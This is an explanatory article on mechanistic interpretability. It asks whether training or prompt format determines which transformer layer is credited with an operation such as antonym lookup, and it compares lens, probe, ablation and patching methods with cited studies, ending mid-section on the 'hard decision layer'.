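# Do training choices or prompt format determine which transformer layers handle a given semantic operation?

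## How a layer is credited with an operation

Transformer language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pass text through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is so small, has 12 layers, and the largest version of Llama 2 has 80. All layers share one design, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how these networks produce their output, and their papers often credit particular layers with particular tasks, such as finding a word's antonym or recalling a country's capital.

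A claim that a particular layer handles an operation rests on a measurement in one trained model with prompts of one form. The operation might happen in another layer if the model were trained differently or the request were worded differently. Finding out which of these matters first requires defining "the layer", because interpretability researchers have several ways of locating it, and these can give different layers for the same model and sentence.

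### One request in two forms

To get the opposite of "hot" from a model, someone can write "The opposite of hot is" or, in the style of program code, "antonym(hot) =". The right continuation in both cases is "cold". The two prompts differ in format but require the same semantic operation, which is mapping a word to its antonym.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Write $h_{\ell,p}$ for the vector at token position $p$ after layer $\ell$. Then

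$$h_{\ell,p} = h_{\ell-1,p} + a_{\ell,p} + m_{\ell,p}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part and $m$ that of its feed-forward part, the MLP. The running sum at one position is the residual stream. Only attention carries information from one position to another, and only forwards: the vector at "hot" can take in "opposite", which stands before it, but never "is", which comes after. At the end of the stack, after layer $L$, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$:

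$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(h_{L,p})\,W_U$$

The logits are scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities. The token "cold" should score highest at the last position, which is "is" in the sentence and "=" in the code version.

A model asked for the opposite of "hot" could compute the antonym in several places. It could produce "cold" at the position of "hot", since the request comes earlier in the prompt, and copy the result to the last position. It could also copy "hot" to the last position and compute the opposite there. Attention consists of parallel units called heads, each of which selects positions to read from and transforms what it reads, so a head could also convert "hot" to "cold" while moving it. The blog post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads that do this in models of various sizes and architectures.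 If a model relies on such a head, no vector at "hot" ever has to contain "cold". A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without a token position.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to look inside is to run the output step early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2 and gave the method its name, the logit lens. To see what it leaves out, write the model's true output in terms of the vector at some intermediate layer $\ell$:

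$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_{\ell,p} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_{k,p}+m_{k,p})\Big)W_U$$

The logit lens sets the sum, everything the later layers would still have added, to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_{\ell,p}) = \text{Norm}(h_{\ell,p})\,W_U$$

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, this reading at "is" first ranks "cold" highest at layer 20. The answer is readable in output terms from that layer on, but the model may have represented it much earlier in some other form. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 had to repeat the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The lens showed the word at the final position only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept some trace of it all along to copy it.

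It is a little surprising that the lens works at all, and nostalgebraist offers two reasons why it does. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. These tendencies don't guarantee that the lens will work. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the residual stream has no built-in coordinate system, so a layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the layers after it, and only the last few layers have to line up with $W_U$.

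Early layers are furthest from that requirement, and readings there are correspondingly poor. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documents several kinds of failure. On a sample passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable prediction in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In most layers of that model, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the paper's comparison, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. In the running example, the lens would return "is" at the position of "is", which gives no information about antonyms.

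Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes and correct each with a learned term. Later layers do not add zero on average, so a constant vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what is missing. The coordinates also drift, more so the more layers lie between, so a matrix $A_\ell$ translates from those of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. The result is the tuned lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

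Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, one pair per layer, to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reading and the model's own final distribution. In every model family tested, the tuned lens is less biased than the logit lens and predicts the output better.

Because the lens is trained to predict the model's final output, its matrix could in principle perform a little of the computation that the model leaves to later layers, and "cold" would then appear too early. A lens fitted to one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training, may also be inaccurate on another, which could distort comparisons between them. The evidence is reassuring for at least one pair of models. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna,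 the LLaMA lens's readings were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output on general text, and not significantly different on a conversation dataset.

Even with a better lens, however, early layers are uninformative about the answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied tuned lenses to four models on Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, and the model replaced about 80% of these by the final layer. A common word is the best guess when the model has gathered little context. A poor early reading can therefore reflect either a fault of the lens or a real lack of information in the model, and the reading alone does not show which.

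*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the plain logit lens predicts well where steering works, meaning where adding a vector to the activations pushes the output in a chosen direction. The logit lens also requires no training. The Jacobian lens, a newer related method, replaces all the later layers with one fitted matrix.

### Probes and their controls

A lens finds information only if it lies in, or a learned map can bring it into, the form of an output prediction. A probe has no such restriction. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, and in the linear case it computes

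$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(A h_{\ell,p} + b)$$

with $A$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples, separately for each layer. If a probe on the vector at "hot" can pick out "cold", then the antonym is decodable there, whether or not the model ever makes use of it.

The difficulty is that the probe may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that has since become standard. They worked with part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar can help with random tags, so a probe that does well on them must be memorising words. They then define

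$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe also learned most of the random tags.

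When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for parts of speech, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). They suspect that word identity is easier to pick up in the first layer, which is close to the input, and that the probe relied on it. Which layer appears to represent parts of speech best therefore depends on whether it is judged by accuracy or selectivity.

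Antonyms are an awkward case for this method because a word, ambiguity aside, determines its antonym. As in a control task, each word has one label whatever the context, so a probe that recognises "hot" can memorise that "cold" goes with it. Testing on words absent from the probe's training data addresses this problem, and can change results considerably. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) probed seven models for the understood subject of a verb, which is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". Several smaller models gave probe accuracies above 90% on the "promised" type. On main verbs absent from the probes' training data, only the largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, kept its high score.

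Token position can leak in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which intermediate states of a written-out chain of reasoning would rescue an answer if copied elsewhere. Early positions in the chain rescue more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

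*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks as a measure of selectivity. Its method, which identifies a property by prompting the language model itself, reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests rank it as the most selective. The paper concludes that one cannot always attribute control accuracy to the probe alone.

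Probe accuracy is also often nearly the same across layers, so researchers have to intervene on a model to learn what it uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a full probe reached its ceiling at every layer of Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model. A much weaker probe, restricted to a single direction, narrowed the candidates to layers 0 to 15 but could not single out layer 5, where interventions had their effect.

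### Taking a layer out

Ablation is the bluntest interference. Researchers remove a component's contribution, or put something uninformative in its place, and see what the model loses. Let $s(x)$ be the logit of "cold" on prompt $x$, and let $\text{do}(\cdot)$ mean that the experimenter forces a value on part of the network while everything downstream responds as usual. For a whole layer,

$$\Delta_{\text{ablate}}(\ell) = s\big(x \mid \text{do}(a_\ell + m_\ell := c)\big) - s(x)$$

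The substitute $c$ can be zero, which leaves the residual stream unchanged by the layer. It can also be the layer's average output over a dataset (mean ablation) or its output on another prompt (resample ablation). A large drop means the model needs the layer to output "cold" on this prompt.

A layer doesn't necessarily handle antonyms just because ablating it hurts performance on an antonym prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an ablation hurts performance if the activations matter for anything in the prompt. For example, a layer that recognises code syntax may well be necessary for "antonym(hot) =" but not for "The opposite of hot is". An ablation study would then show a shift between formats even if the antonym step happened in the same place in both.

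### Copying a state from another prompt

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the one from a chosen second prompt. Take "The opposite of hot is" as the clean prompt and "The opposite of tall is" as the corrupted one, and let the score $s$ now be the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "short". The experimenter runs both prompts and saves the activations. In a third run, one activation from one prompt overwrites its counterpart in the other, and the change in $s$ is the result. This can go in either direction:

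$$\text{Restore}(\ell,p) = s\big(\text{corrupted} \mid \text{do}(h_{\ell,p} := h^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,p})\big) - s(\text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{Corrupt}(\ell,p) = s(\text{clean}) - s\big(\text{clean} \mid \text{do}(h_{\ell,p} := h^{\text{corrupted}}_{\ell,p})\big)$$

Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring an activation "denoising" and corrupting it "noising". Denoising shows whether the activation is enough to bring the answer back, and noising shows whether the answer depends on it.

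The two directions can give different results for the same component. Suppose a component can answer "cold" only when one part of the network supplies the word and another supplies the request, and the corrupted prompt has spoiled both. Restoring one part doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either part in the clean run destroys it. If the two parts are instead redundant, so that each can do the job alone, restoring one is enough to recover the answer, and corrupting one does no harm. Either direction run alone can therefore miss real components.

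Because of the architecture, the effect of restoring a vector also depends on its position. At "hot", restoring works from the lowest layer, where the vector represents little more than the word itself, until later positions have received the relevant information from it. At "is", restoring has no effect until that information arrives, then works through the top layer. The last effective layer at "hot" and the first at "is" both mark the transfer of information between positions. The conversion from "hot" to "cold" could happen before, during or after that transfer.

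The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. Swapping "hot" for "tall" traces the input word, while swapping "opposite" for "meaning" traces the request. There is no reason to expect the same layers for both. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to produce it. In that sense, every layer number from patching is specific to a prompt format.

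Patching can also contradict what a lens seems to show. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for beginners, gives an example using a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower", yet copying that state into "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This is a single patch, but it shows how a state can be enough to produce an answer that the lens does not yet rank first.

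Later experiments rely on function vectors. A function vector is extracted from prompts that show a task, and it makes the model perform that task when researchers add it to the activations. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses patching to find the small set $\mathcal{A}$ of attention heads with the strongest causal effect across tasks. It then sums those heads' average outputs on prompts for task $t$ to get the function vector $v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_j$.

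A circuit is a subset of a model's heads, MLPs and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes it as a computational subgraph that explains how the model solves the task. Researchers usually test whether the subset is sufficient, and, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, they rarely claim that it is the smallest one possible.

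### When other components compensate

A serious weakness of both ablation and corrupting patches is that the rest of the network reacts to them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with how much the answer's logit fell when they ablated the layer. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, which they computed with the model's output matrix as in the logit lens. The fall from ablation should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also removes input that later layers use. In most layers and for most prompts, it was smaller.

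Later layers accounted for the missing part. When the experimenters ablated attention in layer 18 on one prompt, attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the leading token, reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that adds 10 units to the logit for "cold" might therefore appear to add only 3 when measured by ablation.

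Why networks do this is still in dispute. Normalisation plays some part: removing a contribution can shrink the vector, and rescaling then enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this alone can account for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average over many layers, while warning that the data are very noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different account. They had four instruction-tuned models judge statements true or false, and adjusted the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it favours the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a straight line:

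$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope already opposes the signal in the intact model, and an ablation reduces that opposition without activating a backup. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at held-out strengths, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the audited compensation, far below the earlier 30%, but the two figures are shares of different quantities and do not strictly conflict. The evidence is good for this one task and a selected set of units, but it is unknown whether antonyms behave the same way.

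This argument complicates comparisons between prompt formats. Zero ablation and mean ablation correspond to a different point on the $\lambda$ scale for every prompt, depending on how far the normal activation lies from the substitute. Ablating the same layer under "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =" may therefore remove different amounts of signal. If it does, a larger drop for one format would not be evidence about the layer's role.

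Compensation is at least measurable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines the repair due to a component $u$ after the ablation of a set $S$ as

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

where $m$ is the model's performance and freezing prevents $u$ from responding. The tests there covered four groups of heads under three surface templates. Restoring patches suffer less from the problem, since bringing back either of two redundant parts brings back the answer. They have the opposite drawback of crediting both parts, including one that the intact model hardly relies on.

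### Several layers for one operation

The layer number therefore marks a different event in each method. The usual rules for reducing a curve over layers to a single number also differ.

| Method | Event at the layer | Common rule for naming one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit or tuned lens | "cold" becomes readable in output terms | first layer at which "cold" ranks first |
| Probe | the answer becomes decodable by a trained classifier | layer with the highest accuracy or selectivity |
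| Ablation | the answer needs the layer's contribution | layer with the largest drop |
| Corrupting patch | the answer needs the state at one position | layer at which the copy does most damage |
| Restoring patch | the state at one position suffices to change the output | layer at which the copy restores most |

Lu and colleagues applied several of these methods to the same 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, and the layers they identified differed by up to ten. In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has had no instruction tuning, the best probe was at layer 18, and patching in a state from a similar sentence helped most at layers 18 to 20. In the instruction-tuned version, the best probe was at layer 16 and patching helped most at layer 26. In Qwen3-14B Instruct, the best layers were 17 for probing and 27 for patching. They interpret this to mean that instruction tuning leaves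 the information where it was but makes it usable for the output only at a later layer.

That reading needs some caution because the patching sweep began at each model's best probe layer and went upwards, so it could not have found an earlier peak. In base models, the effect was largest at or near that starting layer. The ten-layer gap in the small model also shrinks to seven if only the "promised" sentences are counted, since the best probe layer for those was 19 and patching on them peaked at layer 26. There was no base version of the 14-billion-parameter model to compare. The shift in the small model is still too large for these problems to explain away, but it comes from one model and a short list of sentences.

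Other work separates more sharply the layers that represent a variable from the layers where the model uses it. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds the clearest representation of numerical size at layer 23, but intervening there had little specific effect. At the earlier layer 5, where the representation is fainter, the intervention moved the output about four times as much as a comparison intervention did. The interventions followed a single direction, so late layers might still use size in a more complicated form. In small transformers trained on bracket sequences, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) decoded three variables but found that the model used only one of them.

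The methods sometimes agree. Gupta and colleagues copied states from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question in Pythia-6.9B. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when the states were copied in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied in later layers. The switch occurred at about the layer where the tuned lens had placed it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied gender-associated wording in 1,034 pairs of prompts and found the best probe at layer 5 and the strongest patching effects in layers 0 to 7. That agreement is loose, since the patching effect at layer 22 was only about a sixth below its maximum.

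### Training effects and prompt effects

All this suggests treating the layer as the value of a function. For a given operation, let

$$\ell^* = \mathcal{L}(\theta, f, p, m)$$

where $\theta$ is the checkpoint, $f$ the prompt format, $p$ the token position and $m$ the method, including its rule for naming one layer. A training effect is a change in $\ell^*$ from one checkpoint to another with the format held fixed:

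$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_2, f, p, m) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_1, f, p, m)$$

A prompt effect is a change from one format to another with the checkpoint held fixed:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, f_2, p, m) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, f_1, p, m)$$

Comparisons across prompt formats and across models both keep the token position and the method the same. The word "is" in a natural-language prompt has no exact counterpart in "antonym(hot) =", so "the same position" has to mean the same role, such as the last token of the prompt or of the input word. If the models differ in depth, each layer number is divided by its model's number of layers, and the resulting relative depths are compared.

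The small Qwen3 pair shows why the credited layer must be treated as a function of the method too. From the base to the instruction-tuned model, the credited layer moves two layers earlier by the best probe overall, one layer later by the best probe on the "promised" sentences, and six to eight layers later by patching. Two papers could therefore correctly report opposite training effects for the same pair of models.

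Under these definitions, training and prompt format can jointly determine which layer is credited. The weights determine how the model responds to every prompt, so any prompt effect is a product of training, and a training effect in one format need not appear in another. For example, a base model might find the antonym at layer 15 in both formats, while its chat model does so at layer 15 for the plain sentence and layer 20 for the code version. Neither factor alone explains the shift to layer 20, because changing the training did not move the layer for the plain sentence, and changing the format did not move it in the base model. Only an experiment that tests each checkpoint in each format could reveal this pattern.

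Holding the format fixed between a base model and a chat model is difficult because identical text can resemble one model's training data more than the other's. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers around each turn, and these markers may never have appeared in the base model's training data. Putting the antonym request between those markers therefore suits the chat model but may be unfamiliar input for the base model. Omitting them puts the chat model outside its usual conditions instead.

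## Stages of depth shared by many models

Training and prompt format can change which layer handles an operation only if the operation can move between layers, and the transformer architecture may not let it move far. Every transformer language model takes in tokens and outputs scores for the next token. The first layers receive only vectors for words and pieces of words, and the last few have to produce vectors that the output matrix can convert into scores. A model would then have to work out what "hot" means before finding its antonym, and find the antonym before preparing to output it, whatever its training data or prompt.

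### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) present evidence for a common order of stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment they removed a single layer, so that the residual stream skipped it. In the other they swapped two neighbouring layers. They repeated both experiments at every depth, without retraining, on random text from the Pile, a large public collection.

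The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and interventions at the two ends of the network caused most of the damage. Removing the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer is an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can work in either order.

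They combined these results with probes, the logit lens and counts of certain neurons in models from five families, and proposed four stages.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join word pieces and neighbouring words into whole words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | build up features of meaning from the context | a probe for a word's sense in context does best here, but the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
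| Prediction ensembling | turn those features into candidate next tokens | neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are densest at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | remove unlikely candidates | neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens take over |

An antonym would presumably arise in the second or third stage, but the experiments can't confirm this because they average over random text and do not follow any one operation. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can share a layer, and that individual tokens may take different paths. Models may tolerate the removal of a middle layer either because it contributed little or because later layers compensated for it, as they did in the self-repair experiments of McGrath and colleagues.

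### Running the middle layers in another order

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2025) rearranged the middle of the network much more drastically. Its main models were Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older model with 24 layers that reads text in both directions. The researchers left the first and last layers in place and tried skipping, reversing or shuffling the layers between them, replacing them all with copies of the centre layer, or running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results.

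Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did the most damage by far, and performance soon fell to chance. Shuffling the layers was among the least harmful changes, and even reversing them did less damage than skipping them. The middle layers therefore seem to read and write in a common format, since each can use input from a layer that does not normally precede it. They do not all perform the same function, since copies of one layer could not replace the rest.

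Layer order mattered most for mathematics and abstract reasoning. In one example, Llama 2 7B with its middle layers run in parallel set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.

The appendix to *Transformer Layers as Painters* extends the comparison to other models. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters degraded in similar ways when they lost the same share of their layers, which supports using relative depth to compare models of different sizes. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B. Pythia-6.9B tolerated layer reordering less well, possibly because it runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel rather than in sequence, or because its training data differ.

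### Scoring by likelihood and by generation

Whether a middle or late layer looks dispensable depends partly on how researchers score the answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Two of their three scoring methods compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, and the third had the model write out its answer. Under both probability-based methods, only removing the earliest layers lowered scores much. When the model wrote out its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops.

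The difference is easier to see in symbols. For a question $x$ with four options, likelihood scoring in its simplest form takes

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(a \mid x)$$

Generation, if the model always picks the most probable token, takes

$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, n$$

where $V$ is the whole vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is what the model has written so far. Suppose that removing a late layer makes some irrelevant token more probable than all four letters. Likelihood scoring ignores that token, and the answer still counts as correct if the right letter beats the other three. In generation the model writes the irrelevant token and then has to continue from it.

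Small errors also accumulate over long answers. If removing a layer makes each token wrong with probability 0.02, independently of the others, a 100-token answer is entirely correct with probability $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, compared with 0.98 for a single-token answer. The layer therefore seems vital when tested on long answers and almost useless when tested on single tokens, even though it contributes the same amount to each token in both tests.

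Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning depends on the middle and deep layers. Their evidence fits this, but longer outputs also offer more chances to fail. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense scored by likelihood, removing early layers from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 0.3, while removing later ones barely lowered it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B caused large drops, exceeding 0.5 in the worst cases. These two tests differ in both task and scoring, so the MMLU comparison is cleaner. Layer 35 is also the last layer of Qwen3-8B, and removing it could disrupt almost any written output, whether or not it involves reasoning.

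The same objection applies in part to Sun and colleagues, who also used GSM8K as their mathematics benchmark. It cannot explain all their results, because performance also fell steeply on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Song and colleagues found the GSM8K drops at layers 6, 23 and 35 whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. More examples raised the model's accuracy but did not change which layers mattered most. Adding examples is a small change of format, however, and later research on layers critical for mathematics tests the stability of such layers in more detail.

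In the notation $\mathcal{L}(\theta, f, p, m)$, scoring is part of the method $m$. A study that scored a base model by likelihood and its chat version by generation could appear to show that the important layers had moved deeper, even if training had not changed them.

### Architecture or training

The similar stages in many models could come from their architecture or from their training, since most of these models learned to predict the next token from similar text. Models with no training or unusual training help separate the two explanations.

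In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "Four months from May is". Altering the vector at the starting month changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while altering the vector at the last token did so mainly in the last third. As with restoring patches, this boundary may only mark when the information reaches the last token.

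Haim and McNamee also measured how many independent directions the vectors occupied at each layer. Untrained models, used as a control, had a very different profile from trained ones, so depth alone did not produce the trained models' pattern.

Training also makes layers depend on one another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much the output of one layer changes when an earlier layer is present. Write $g_i(h)$ for what layer $i$ adds to the residual stream when its input is $h$. For an earlier layer $i$ and a later layer $j$, the dependence is

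$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

Kim and Lim measured how much layer $j$'s contribution changes when layer $i$ is removed, relative to the size of layer $j$'s actual contribution. A value of zero means layer $j$ does the same thing with or without layer $i$. They extended the measure to effects that appear only when several layers are present together. In Pythia-1.4B, the average for neighbouring pairs rose from 0.35 at initialisation to 0.58 after training. For groups of six neighbouring layers, it rose from 0.02 to 1.23. The values rose clearly above their starting level only after about 2 billion tokens of training. They increased for every group size from two to six in all seven models studied.

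The training objective can reverse which layers are redundant. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with LLaDA-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture but was trained to fill in masked tokens throughout a text. LLaDA's early layers produce the most similar representations, whereas Llama's early layers produce distinct ones and its later layers more similar ones. When half the weights were removed, taking more from early layers than from deep ones gave LLaDA an 8.4% advantage over the reverse allocation and Llama an 8.4% disadvantage.

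The two large models differ in more than their objective, so Conzelmann and colleagues also trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in objective. They conclude that the objective is responsible for the difference. Another diffusion model, DREAM-7B, started from the trained weights of Qwen 2.5 7B and kept almost the same pattern of similarity between layers. Continued training with a new objective evidently does not always erase the organisation that the first training produced. However, redundancy is only indirect evidence of what a layer does, and much of the similarity in LLaDA came from one channel with unusually large activations.

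The architecture still has an influence. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied models that send their vectors through the same block of layers several times. In Ouro, which was trained with this looping from the start, attention spreads over the text in a pattern within one loop that closely resembles the pattern over the full depth of Llama models, and it repeats in the next loop. Huginn, another looped model, matched no ordinary model in the comparison. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's normalisation of the residual stream at every layer, which suppresses the very large activations that usually drive these stages. To test this, they removed the MLP that produces such activations in an ordinary model, and that model's stages changed too.

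Models for other kinds of data also depart from the pattern. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) finds stages in models that make predictions from tables, but they are distributed differently over the layers. The architecture plausibly constrains what the earliest and latest layers of a language model do. The evidence suggests that training organises much of what happens in the layers between, and that language models resemble each other partly because they are trained in similar ways.

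### How much room a stage leaves

Even a universal order of stages would not determine which layer handles a particular operation, because a stage can span many layers. A third of a 32-layer model is ten or eleven layers. If a chat model computed an antonym at layer 15 for a plain sentence and at layer 20 for the same request written as code, the prompt format would have moved the operation by five layers, but both layers would still be in the middle third.

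Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) give another example of this coarse agreement between models in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*. In Pythia, Qwen and Apertus models, surface features such as sentence length were more strongly related to the geometry of an early layer, and grammatical structure to that of later layers. In Pythia-6.9B they sampled layers 2, 16 and 31, which is enough to show a progression but not to tell whether an operation happens at layer 15 or 20. The sensory, workspace and motor bands that researchers have more recently described with the Jacobian lens also show a progression without locating an operation that precisely.

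### Steering methods in 36 models

If operations had a fixed relative depth, methods that intervene at a particular depth should transfer reasonably well between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of its three methods, function vectors and task vectors, aim to make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Task vectors replace the state at one layer with a state from a prompt that does contain examples and, unlike function vectors, don't involve selecting attention heads. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capitals, past tenses and translations.

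Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors using the best layer for each model and task, which gave both methods an advantage. They counted how often a vector achieved at least 90% of the accuracy the model reached with five examples. With the standard settings, function vectors did so in 20% of model–task combinations. Searching over the number of heads and the strength of the vector raised this to 52%. Task vectors did so in 35%. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked.

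The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction with a logit-lens reading from an earlier layer, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually. It had worked well in the first Llama models, but of the other models in a set of ten, only Pythia improved substantially on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. In the models examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so the earlier reading did little to distinguish them.

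Steering can fail even if the operation has not moved to a different layer, because the added vector may be too weak or the relevant information may be spread over many heads. For country capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, function vectors had no effect until they included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. An operation spread over that many heads may not happen in a single layer.

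Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the number of layers and heads, the type of attention, vocabulary size and other design choices, but found no clear pattern. Because the models also differed in their data and training, this is only weak evidence against an architectural explanation. Post-training also had inconsistent effects. On average, post-trained models responded better than their base models to function vectors but worse to task vectors.

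### The layer at which a multiple-choice answer settles

A more precise claim for a fixed layer comes from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at every layer. Let $\bar r_\ell$ be the average rank, at layer $\ell$, of the letter that the model finally chooses. The hard decision layer is where that letter rises most sharply towards first place:

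$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell \left(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\right)$$

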